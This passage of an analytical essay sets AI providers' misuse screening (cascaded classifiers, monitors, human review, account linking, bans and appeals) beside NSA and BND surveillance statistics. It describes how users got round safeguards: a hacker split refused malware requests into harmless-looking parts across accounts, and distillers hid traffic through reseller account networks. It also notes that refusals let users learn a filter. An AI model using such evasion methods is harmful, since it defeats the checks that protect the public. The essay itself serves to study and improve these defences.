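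A person changes the calculation. Suppose the probe costs 0.001 cents per conversation, the classifier 0.1 cents and a human review 200 cents, which would pay for four minutes at $30 an hour. If the probe and the classifier each pass on 1% of what they receive, the average cost is

0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.022 cents

The reviewer reads one conversation in 10,000 but accounts for about 91% of the cost (0.02 of 0.022 cents). Halving the number of conversations the classifier sends to the reviewer would save 0.01 cents, while making the probe free would save 0.001 cents.

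This is a good reason to put a reasoning monitor in front of the reviewer. Suppose the monitor costs one cent per conversation, ten times as much as the classifier, and passes a tenth of the conversations it receives to the reviewer. The average cost then falls from 0.022 to 0.0041 cents. With these numbers, the monitor would save money at any price below 180 cents per conversation, so a company could let it reason at length about each one.

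The formula doesn't account for dangerous conversations that never reach a reviewer. If the probe catches 95% of them, and the classifier and the monitor each catch 90% of those they receive, the reviewer gets 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. Adding the monitor made screening much cheaper, but it also discarded a tenth of the dangerous conversations the reviewer would otherwise have seen.

Companies can also make each review cheaper. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise long evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions. Halving the time per case would nearly halve the total cost in the first example. But a reviewer who relies on the summary may repeat its mistakes, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a person check.

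### Differences between companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put a cheap filter before an expensive one, but the filters do different jobs.

| | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (system tested in December 2025) | Google (research on Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
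| Text checked | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Prompts |
| First stage | Looks for the subject | Looks for a harmful exchange | Looks for a harmful prompt |
| Second stage | Reasoning monitor | Text classifier, combined with the probe | Language model, for uncertain cases |

Filtering only by subject is easier and may be less likely to miss a disguised request, but it leaves more work for the next stage. The Anthropic and Google systems in the table end with an automatic decision, but OpenAI's account-level checks can start with a similar filter and lead to human review.

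OpenAI also varies its filters by user. Security researchers and biology organisations can apply for trusted access, which allows some work that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate for requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable rose from 2.4% under the standard safeguards to 92% under a form of trusted access for defenders. OpenAI treats accounts that seem risky more strictly than normal. It assesses accounts partly to decide which users to trust with fewer restrictions, whereas American agencies assess accounts before reading messages in order to choose whom to monitor.

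OpenAI still monitors users who have trusted access and traffic from products built on its models. A tutoring company, for example, might send the questions of thousands of pupils through one business account. If it attaches a safety identifier to each pupil's messages, OpenAI can restrict a pupil who keeps asking about explosives without restricting the others. When an app's users try to create or upload child abuse images, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can ban those users. OpenAI bans developers who let the problem continue.

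OpenAI has made Zero Data Retention commitments to some business customers, and it applies them to a newer system that monitors its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for actions their users didn't ask for. The system can pause a conversation, but because of these commitments OpenAI can't always give a detailed explanation afterwards. The commitments would presumably also make it hard for a reviewer to reconstruct a case of misuse.

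### How a provider's position differs from a wiretapper's

An AI provider takes part in the conversation, so encryption doesn't hide the text from it. The provider doesn't have to choose a cable, reassemble packets or remove domestic traffic. It can also screen many languages without compiling search terms for each, since a model that can answer a question in Portuguese can usually classify it too.

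The account details in the log also save a provider some of the work an intelligence analyst does to identify who sent a message, although the name may be false and several people may share an account. When a business customer sends many people's messages without identifiers, the provider knows little about any of them, and its position is closer to that of an agency intercepting a cable that carries many people's traffic.

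The greatest difference from government interception is that an AI provider can refuse a request. The BND's computers can copy a hacker's message but the message still reaches its destination, whereas OpenAI can stop an answer mid-sentence, before it has decided whether the user is dangerous. This makes an automatic decision more acceptable, because a chemistry student who loses one answer can rephrase the question or go to a library. But a refusal reveals the filter, and a determined user can learn from each failed attempt. Agencies avoid this by keeping their search terms secret.

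A provider can also ask users to explain suspicious activity, which an interception agency can hardly do. When security work looks suspicious, OpenAI may prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which gives legitimate researchers a way to clear up the suspicion.

AI providers, however, generally see much less of a person's life than the government can. The FBI could follow a suspect from one communications platform to another, but OpenAI's reviewers mainly see what a user did on OpenAI's services. They may read a detailed plan and have no way of knowing whether the user has bought a weapon or whether the intended victim exists.

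A provider that doesn't trust its filters can also withhold the product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to help safety and security measures keep up with development. According to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026), it will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

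Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a developer's safeguards, and how it tests them, determine whether people can misuse its AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but he considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. The pause suggests that the results from January had not settled the matter for Anthropic, perhaps because they covered only some kinds of weapons and an older model. The pause also costs Anthropic sales, so the company has a strong commercial reason to improve its filters and to decide that they are good enough.

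## What do contacts, accounts and traffic patterns add to the words?

A filter that scores one conversation at a time can miss a person who splits a project among ten accounts, because each request may look harmless on its own. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when suspects use code words or encryption. In both cases, metadata can reveal connections that the text doesn't, such as a telephone number that two suspects both call or a bank card used to pay for several accounts.

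### Contact chaining

Agencies look for these connections mainly by contact chaining. An analyst lists everyone who has been in contact with a starting point, called a seed, such as the chemicals dealer's address, and then lists those people's contacts. Each step is called a hop. One hop from the dealer reaches the purchasing clerk, and a second reaches the clerk's colleagues, landlord and dentist. The second hop might also reach a freight agent who works for two of the dealer's other customers. The agent has never written to the dealer, so a search for the dealer's address would miss them.

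The lists grow quickly. If everyone has d contacts and no two people have a contact in common, the number of people within h hops, including the person at the start, is

1 + d + d² + … + dʰ = (dʰ⁺¹ − 1) / (d − 1)

With 100 contacts each, this gives:

| Hops | People added at this hop | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,101 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,101 |

The formula comes from *MetaPhone* (2013), a Stanford study of volunteers' phone records. If each person has 40 contacts, three hops reach 64,000 people, but commentators at the time often quoted 2.5 million. According to the study, they were apparently counting a fourth step, because the call records of people at the third hop also contain the numbers of whoever they spoke to.

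Real totals can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Friends and colleagues share many contacts, so multiplying 100 by 100 counts some people several times. But a few numbers have far more than 100 contacts. If the dealer has called a bank that 50,000 other people also call, all of them are within two hops of the dealer, about five times as many people as the other 99 contacts would add. *MetaPhone* also found that outgoing Skype calls appeared to come from a small set of shared numbers, so two strangers who had each received a Skype call could seem to be two hops apart.

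### What the phone records produced

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk, along with the content of some international communications. From 2006 the agency instead collected the phone records under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records. Certain phone companies handed over nearly all their call records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years. Analysts were supposed to start a search from a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to terrorism.

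The NSA did not always keep to this. For two and a half years it automatically compared new records with an "alert list" on which almost 90% of the numbers did not meet the standard, according to the President's Review Group, a panel Barack Obama appointed after Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

In 2012 the NSA used 288 numbers and other identifiers as starting points and sent the FBI 12 tips. It usually followed contacts for two hops, and very rarely three. If each number had 100 contacts and none of the contact lists overlapped, analysts drew on about 2.9 million numbers to produce those tips, or 240,000 per tip. This crude estimate gives an idea of how many people of no interest chaining brings in.

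Most of the leads that the NSA did pass on were also of little use to the FBI. A 2009 report by the Inspectors General, or internal watchdogs, of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI describes two FBI studies of leads from Bush's original programme. In the first, the FBI sampled leads from late 2001 to the end of 2005 and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, which meant helping to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant. The second study covered leads from August 2004 to January 2006 and found no significant contributions. Because the programme collected content as well as metadata, these results don't measure contact chaining alone.

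At 1.2%, the FBI would have to follow up about 83 leads to find a useful one. If each took an agent two days, that would be about 167 days of work, which a government might well accept to find one terrorist. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the Inspectors General that the FBI had to follow every lead and that he would not dismiss a programme because of its percentage of hits. But some of his agents complained that the reports contained too little detail about the foreign suspects, and field managers wanted more freedom to put the better leads first. CIA officials also found much of the reporting vague. Secrecy probably caused some of this, but a call record by itself also gives an agent very little information, since it doesn't show what the two people discussed.

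In January 2014 the federal oversight board published its own review of the Section 215 phone records. The intelligence agencies had put forward 12 cases as successes. The board sorted these by what the records had contributed, placing some cases in more than one category.

| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a suspect or plot abroad had no US connection | 5 |
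| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified a previously unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery or disruption of a plot | 0 |

The previously unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The agencies had chosen the examples themselves, presumably the best they had.

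Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records and the NSA obtained only those within two hops of a number that a court had approved. According to PCLOB, 14 court orders in 2018 still brought in 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.4 million numbers per order. If each number had 100 contacts, two hops would reach only about 10,000 numbers. Some orders may have covered several starting numbers, but highly connected numbers probably explain much of the difference. The records included calls from numbers that businesses used for marketing, and one such number can link a suspect to a very large number of other people.

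Two members of PCLOB, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, pointed out in 2020 that the replacement programme had cost more than $100 million over the three years it ran. The NSA worked hard to correct errors in the data, but the errors kept recurring, and by 2020 the programme was dormant.

### Speed, history and ruling people out

Defenders of the programmes argued that counting foiled plots was the wrong test. The NSA could retrieve a number's contacts almost at once because the records were already in its database, whereas a request to the phone companies might take days. It also had five years of records, while regulations required the companies to keep only 18 months. Two other members of PCLOB, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, defended the second hop in 2020. If suspect A often calls B, who seems unremarkable, investigators have no reason to look into B until the second hop shows that B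 is also in touch with suspect C. Adam Klein, who chaired PCLOB at the time, thought metadata might become more important as encryption hides more content.

Chaining can also help rule people out. If a terrorist abroad turns out to have no contacts in the United States, the FBI can use its staff elsewhere. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Bush's programme began, told the Inspectors General that the programme had helped show that terrorist cells were less embedded in the country than officials had feared.

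The President's Review Group was wary of this argument because the NSA had only some of the records of a few phone companies. A plotter whose accomplice uses another company would appear to have no accomplice, so an absence of calls is reassuring only if the records are nearly complete. The group also judged that investigators could have obtained the useful information in time with conventional orders for particular records.

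The arguments about speed and second hops support giving investigators a way to trace contacts quickly, but they are less convincing as reasons to collect everyone's records in advance. The agencies' own examples included four urgent investigations, and the records did not help stop an attack in any of them.

### Linking accounts without a contact list

Chatbot users mostly write to the model rather than to each other, so an AI provider has no ready-made list of who knows whom. It can instead link accounts that share details.

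A card that pays for six accounts suggests that they have one owner. Accounts that share a network address are in the same household or office, or behind the same virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's own address by routing traffic through another computer. Accounts may also be linked if they start and stop together, or if one takes over when another reaches its usage limit. Repeated prompts can be a sign of a shared operator too, because someone who runs many accounts is likely to paste the same text into all of them. If a new account appears an hour after a ban and continues work on the same code, it probably belongs to the banned user.

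The provider can chain through these details much as an analyst chains through phone calls. It can go from a banned account to its payment card, then to other accounts charged to that card, and then to the network addresses those accounts use. The number of accounts also grows in a similar way. A card may lead to two more accounts, but the address of a large VPN may lead to 50,000.

Several weak links together can be much more informative than any one of them. The FBI caught a bank robber by comparing lists of the mobile phones that had been near different robberies. The lists contained about 150,000 numbers, nearly all belonging to bystanders, but very few people have a reason to be near several robberies. A provider can similarly look for accounts that share a network address, a working pattern and an unusual prompt with a banned account, even if thousands of accounts share any one of those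 details.

### Campaigns that look harmless one message at a time

OpenAI investigates behaviour over time because isolated exchanges often reveal too little. According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, changing code or building a website. Between February 2024 and the report's publication, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

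In one case, OpenAI's models refused a Russian-speaking hacker's openly malicious requests. The hacker then used several accounts to ask for components instead, and apparently assembled them into malware elsewhere. Many of these components have legitimate uses. But the hacker kept returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested to OpenAI that they were developing a tool and not just experimenting.

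Another group, which wrote in Korean, seems to have divided its work by account. One account dealt with browser extensions, for example, and another with setting up Windows servers. Many of the accounts were active during the same narrow periods. A reviewer who opened only one might have seen ordinary programming work. The activity resembled a hacking campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security company Trellix had described and that researchers associate with North Korea. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm who was behind them.

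A detail from outside the chatbot sometimes provides the link. OpenAI also banned a set of accounts that wrote in Chinese and asked for help with malware and phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or install malware). At least one account was registered with an e-mail address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. This is a match on an identifier, much like the agencies' searches for a known address. An AI provider can make such a match only if someone outside the company has published or shared the address.

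What users write still matters after the provider has grouped their accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, run through a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer's access to the models. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and staff, and produce daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. One user who asked for tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. OpenAI estimated that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this mainly on claims in the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

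Without text like this, many of the clues in the 2026 reports would be weak. In another case, OpenAI noted that the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland, were active mostly during Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs. A student in Shanghai would probably do the same, using a VPN because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. The clues help establish where people are, but these users looked suspicious because they asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings, and drafted e-mails that seemed intended to win the recipients' trust under false pretences.

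Investigators also have to decide when the evidence linking accounts is too weak to rely on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) connects a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to a wider network of fake accounts on X. The X accounts reposted each other's material, and some quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. One had also shared images that appeared in an operation OpenAI had exposed in 2025. OpenAI didn't think the images were enough to prove that the two operations were connected, which seems right, since anyone can copy an image.

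### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Misuse is hardest to recognise from single messages when none of them asks for anything forbidden. Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, can be misuse of this kind. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using Claude to build a competitor.

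Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by exchanging more than 16 million messages and answers with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing |
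| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and a match with its product plans |

Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The prompts were also unremarkable. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition alone would not have been suspicious, since a firm that summarises contracts may also send one template thousands of times a day.

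Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch by supposedly separate accounts is good evidence that someone is controlling them together, although ordinary customers also try new models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has not published the logs that would let outsiders check its attributions. But the accusation has some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Fortune (2026) describes a remaining dispute over where copying ends and standard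 industry practice begins. Account linking cannot settle that dispute, because it can show that one organisation controlled the accounts but not what that organisation was entitled to do with the answers.

### Innocent users in the same cluster

Banning one account rarely stops a campaign like this. The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to detect.

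Some of those customers may only have wanted cheap access to Claude, or access from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Their requests came from the same accounts as the copying, so a ban would cut them off too. They would also find it hard to appeal, because the accounts were not in their names. Like the shared Skype numbers in the phone records, the reseller makes strangers look like associates.

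Shared office networks and payment cards can cause similar mistakes. Suppose a firm has 300 employees who each have a chatbot account, and one of them uses it to write malware. All 300 accounts connect through the office network, and the firm's card pays for them. If the provider banned every account that matched the offender's on both details, it would also ban 299 innocent people. Two matching details normally make a stronger case than one, but here both match because everybody works for the same firm. If the firm also gave its staff a standard prompt, the accounts would match on a third detail, but this wouldn't be further evidence of guilt.

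A provider can reduce these errors by giving less weight to details that many accounts share. If exactly one of the 299 other accounts also belongs to the offender, an account picked at random has a 0.3% chance of being the offender's. If a private card pays for just one other account, the chance is much higher, although that account might belong to the offender's daughter. In either case, it would be safer for a reviewer to check what the linked account has done before the provider bans it.

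Providers can also make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Genuine students and researchers therefore have to prove more about themselves to use the same programmes.

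## How many of the flags are false alarms?

In 2010 the BND searched international traffic for approved terms related to terrorism, the arms trade and people smuggling, as it later did for cyberattacks. The terms matched more than 37 million communications, and the agency judged 213 of them relevant to intelligence. These figures come from *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2* (2012) by the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the parliamentary committee that oversees Germany's intelligence agencies.

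| Subject | Search terms (first half of the year, second half) | Matches | Relevant items | Matches per relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International terrorism | 1,944, then 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 | About 352,000 |
| Arms proliferation | 12,843, then 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 | About 150,000 |
| People smuggling | 313, then 321 | 45,655 | 4 | About 11,000 |
| Total | 15,100, then 15,433 | 37,338,517 | 213 | About 175,000 |

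The share of relevant matches was higher in 2009, when the terrorism and arms search terms matched 6,841,725 communications and 278 were relevant, or about one in 25,000. In 2010 the matches for those two subjects rose more than fivefold, while the relevant items fell by a quarter to 209.

### E-mail and spam

Of the terrorism matches in 2010, 10,208,525 were e-mails and 4,804 were not. The committee listed none of the 29 relevant items as an e-mail. Seventeen came from web forums, five were voice calls and seven were metadata records. If all 29 came from the 4,804 matches that were not e-mails, about one in 166 of those was relevant. Leaving out the metadata records, which may have been about e-mails, gives one in 218.

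The smuggling figures have the same pattern. All but 56 of the matches were e-mails, but all four relevant items were voice calls. E-mail was of some use on the arms trade, where the 180 relevant items were 12 e-mails, 94 faxes and 74 voice calls.

The figure of one in 175,000 therefore mostly reflects how badly the search of e-mails worked. If the BND had stopped searching e-mail for terrorism terms that year, it would have lost at most seven relevant items. But it couldn't have known this beforehand, and one e-mail about a planned bombing might have justified the whole search.

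The committee blamed spam, which by general estimates made up about 90% of the world's e-mail. Some of the search terms were common words connected with current events, and spam often contains such words. Spam probably explains the sharp rise in matches, since the committee noted a surge of it in the first half of the year and a gradual decline afterwards.

Spam is less convincing as an explanation for the low precision. If 90% of the matches were spam and the BND had removed all of it, 3.7 million matches would have remained, still about 17,500 for each relevant item. Spam would have to have made up 99.94% of the matches for one in 100 of the rest to be relevant. The search terms may have matched that much spam, but they could also have matched ordinary e-mails about the news.

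Spam makes the figures less alarming for privacy, because an advertisement sent to a million people contains no private information and a computer can delete most spam. The committee didn't publish how many of the 37 million matches a person opened, so the figure is not a count of private messages that someone read.

### A much smaller search

The BND now captures far fewer communications. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024), the BND used 1,440 search terms for three subjects in the first half of 2022 and captured 351 communications. In the second half, it used 1,286 terms for the same subjects and captured 192. It wrote 22 intelligence reports based on these terms. In 2021, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the BND captured 691 communications and wrote 59 reports.

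Between 2010 and 2022, the number of search terms fell to about a tenth, but the number of communications fell by a factor of nearly 69,000. The cut in terms can't explain most of this drop unless the BND removed the terms that matched the most communications. It may have given up common words, removed spam earlier or stopped searching most e-mail. The counting may also have changed. The 2010 figures cover communications that "qualified" under the search terms, while the later ones cover those the BND "captured", which could be a later stage.

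In 2021 the BND wrote one report for every 12 communications it captured, and in 2022 one for every 25. These ratios don't measure the same thing as the figure of one in 175,000, because an analyst may combine several relevant messages in a single report, or keep a relevant message without writing about it.

The figure needed for a proper comparison exists but is secret. Members of parliament from the Left party asked how many of the communications captured in 2022 and 2023 were relevant. In its reply, *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (Bundesregierung, July 2026), the German government refused to answer but confirmed that the oversight committee receives the figure.

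The government argued that suspects could draw conclusions about the agencies' methods and change how they communicate. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the number of search terms for each subject, which the members had also asked for. It is a weak objection to publishing one total for relevant messages, because knowing how many the BND had found would not show a smuggler how to avoid detection.

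### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

A filter's precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose a filter receives N messages. If the base rate is b, then bN of them are of the kind sought, and with recall r the filter flags rbN of those. The other (1 − b)N messages are innocent, and with a false-positive rate f the filter flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels out N and leaves

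precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When the target is rare and most flags are wrong, precision is close to br/f, where b is the share of traffic that is a target, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. If the target becomes ten times rarer, precision falls to about a tenth, even though the filter is as good as before. Better recall can't make up for this, because a filter that already finds half of the targets can at most double its precision by finding the rest. The false-positive rate has much more room for improvement, since an engineer might reduce it from 1% to 0.001%.

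The formula also shows why a cascade works. Written as odds, meaning correct flags divided by false ones, it becomes

odds that a flag is correct = b / (1 − b) × r / f

Each stage multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by its own r/f. Two mediocre filters in a row can therefore do as well as one excellent filter, if the second works as well on the material the first passes to it as it did in testing.

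The BND's false-positive rate can't be calculated from its figures, because the committee didn't publish how much traffic the BND searched. If relevant messages were rare enough, the search terms could have excluded well over 99% of innocent messages and still produced only one relevant match in 175,000.

### A billion conversations a day

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The first filter catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and flags 1% of the innocent ones. The second filter catches 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives and flags 1% of the innocent ones.

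| | Dangerous conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | One in a million |
| After the first filter | 950 | About 10 million | One in 10,500 |
| After the second filter | 855 | About 100,000 | One in 118 |

Reviewers would receive 100,855 conversations a day. At five minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours of reading, which would take 1,050 people working eight hours every day, or about 1,470 working five days a week. Together, the filters remove 99.99% of the innocent conversations, but reviewers would still read 117 innocent ones for each dangerous one. The FBI's first study of leads from Bush's surveillance programme found that a similar share were useful.

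If the second filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the innocent conversations it received, the reviewers would get 10,855 conversations instead, and 113 people could read them. Raising the first filter's recall from 95% to 100% would send the reviewers only 45 more dangerous conversations and leave their workload almost unchanged. A company can therefore save staff by reducing false positives, but it needs higher recall to miss fewer attacks. Adjusting the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other.

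Small error rates add up over time for an individual user. In this example, an innocent conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a reviewer. Someone who has five conversations a day has 1,825 a year, and if the mistakes were random, the chance that a reviewer would read at least one of them would be about one in six. In practice, the risk depends on what the user writes about. A crime writer's conversations may reach reviewers every month, while those of someone who asks only for recipes may never do so.

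Anthropic can also run several classifiers at once, each for a particular type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent conversations, and never the same ones, together they would flag 1%. Adding a classifier for a new type of harm therefore creates work for reviewers even if nobody attempts that kind of misuse.

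Human reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations and judge 1% of the innocent ones to be dangerous. They would send on about 770 dangerous conversations and 1,000 innocent ones. Even after two filters and a careful human review, more than half of the conversations they sent on would be false alarms. Investigators would then have to sort these out by looking at the account's history or other information the reviewers didn't see.

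### When filters make the same mistakes

Real cascades produce more false alarms than this arithmetic suggests. A company usually measures a filter's false-positive rate on a broad sample of conversations, of which the second filter might wrongly flag 1%. But in a cascade, the only innocent conversations that reach the second filter are those the first wrongly flagged, such as thrillers, role-playing games and questions from worried parents, and the second is likely to wrongly flag many of these too.

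Suppose that 5% of the first filter's 10 million false alarms are fiction that looks like a real plan, and that the second filter wrongly flags half of these. It would then send 250,000 of these 500,000 conversations to the reviewers. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9.5 million, or 95,000. Including the 855 dangerous conversations, the reviewers would receive 345,855 a day instead of 100,855. The company would need about 3,600 reviewers, and about one in 400 of the conversations they received would be dangerous.

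If the two filters made the same mistakes, the second would remove no false alarms. This could happen if a company trained both on the same examples, or trained the second on the first one's decisions.

When the two filters make similar mistakes, they send reviewers more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous conversations. If their mistakes are independent, the first filter catches 950 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and the second catches 90% of those, leaving 855. But if the 50 that the first filter misses are all among the 100 that the second would miss, the two filters together catch 900.

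A company can reduce the overlap by giving each filter different information, as Anthropic did with its probe and text classifier. A filter that checks the account's history might detect that a user has been writing the same novel for months, while two filters that read only the latest message would both miss it. The company can also train the second filter on the first one's false alarms, so that it learns to recognise such cases when it receives them.

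### Bans, appeals and reversals

The main public figures from AI companies cover what happens after screening. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It also published the same three measures for the second half of 2024.

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
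| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

Most of the growth is recent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned only 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Anthropic has also broadened its stated reasons for bans. On earlier pages it listed only violations of the usage policy, which sets out forbidden uses of Claude. On the 2026 page it added breaches of the terms of service and of the rules about which countries it serves. Some of the 11.4 million bans may therefore have nothing to do with dangerous conversations, so we can't use them to calculate how often a misuse classifier is wrong.

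The success rate of appeals more than doubled between the two periods. Anthropic may have become more careless about bans or more willing to correct them, or the mix of cases may have changed. A customer wrongly banned for being in an unsupported country can probably prove the mistake more easily than a novelist can prove that a question about bombs was for a novel.

Reversals almost certainly understate the number of wrongful bans. More than 96% of bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. Some of those users knew that the ban was justified, but others may have opened a new account, switched to another chatbot or not known that they could appeal. OpenAI says only that it "may" give users the details and reasons when it acts against them, and users who don't know what they are accused of will find it hard to contest. It also warns that misuse of its complaints process can lead to action, which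 may discourage innocent users who are unsure of their case.

An innocent user can also lose an appeal, because the person deciding it may have no more information than the first reviewer and may make the same mistake. And many errors never lead to a ban that could be appealed. The table above doesn't include cases where a reviewer reads an innocent conversation and dismisses the flag, or where an automatic filter refuses a harmless question.

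A crude calculation shows how uncertain the number of wrongful bans is. If Anthropic's 42,000 reversals were all of its wrongful bans in the first half of 2026, the error rate would be 0.37%. If the share of innocent users among those who didn't appeal matched the share of appeals that succeeded, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The higher figure is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal, and fraudsters who open accounts by the thousand are unlikely to appeal for each one. The true number could still be higher, since some innocent users lose their appeals. It could also be lower than 42,000, because Anthropic may have given some guilty users a second chance, and some reversals may concern bans from 2025.

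Users of online platforms in the EU win appeals much more often. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Most of these decisions came from platforms that host users' posts, and many concerned a single post, so the difference is weak evidence that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. A company can also have a low reversal rate because it rejects appeals too readily.

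OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives headline totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes separate data for the EU. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts each action separately, even when several concern the same piece of content, and puts warnings in the same category as suspensions. The number of suspensions is therefore higher than the number of people who lost their accounts. OpenAI also closed some user reports after finding no violation, so reports from users can be false alarms too.

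The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. This could eventually give outsiders a better measure than appeals, depending on how each company calculates the rate. If a company counts only decisions that users successfully challenged, its rate will miss the same errors that appeals miss. A better method would be to have people check a random sample of automated decisions without knowing what the system decided.

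### Reports of child abuse images

AI companies' reports of child abuse images are a useful test of their screening, because the police can investigate whether a crime took place. OpenAI and Anthropic send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025.

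The number of reports doesn't measure the number of offenders, because OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, for example if the image turns up in different accounts. It also sends supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case. The 69% increase in reports may come from more abuse, more users, better detection or more reports per case.

Anthropic divides its reports by how it found the material, which gives some idea of where mistakes are likely. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. Another 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming or an immediate danger to a child.

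A hash match identifies the image reliably but is weaker evidence against the account holder, since somebody else may have used the account or the account holder may have uploaded the image to ask where to report it. An image in the library may also not be criminal in the user's country. A classifier's flag can be wrong in all of these ways, and the classifier can also misjudge the image itself, for instance by mistaking a family beach photograph for abuse.

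Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the hash reports and 20% of the classifier reports were mistaken, or about 126 and 404 reports. The classifier would then account for 13% of all reports but more than three quarters of the mistakes. A single error rate for all reports would therefore overstate the error rate of hash matching and understate the classifier's. The real rates can't be calculated from the companies' totals. To measure them, the police would have to record, for each report, how the company found the material and whether it was criminal.

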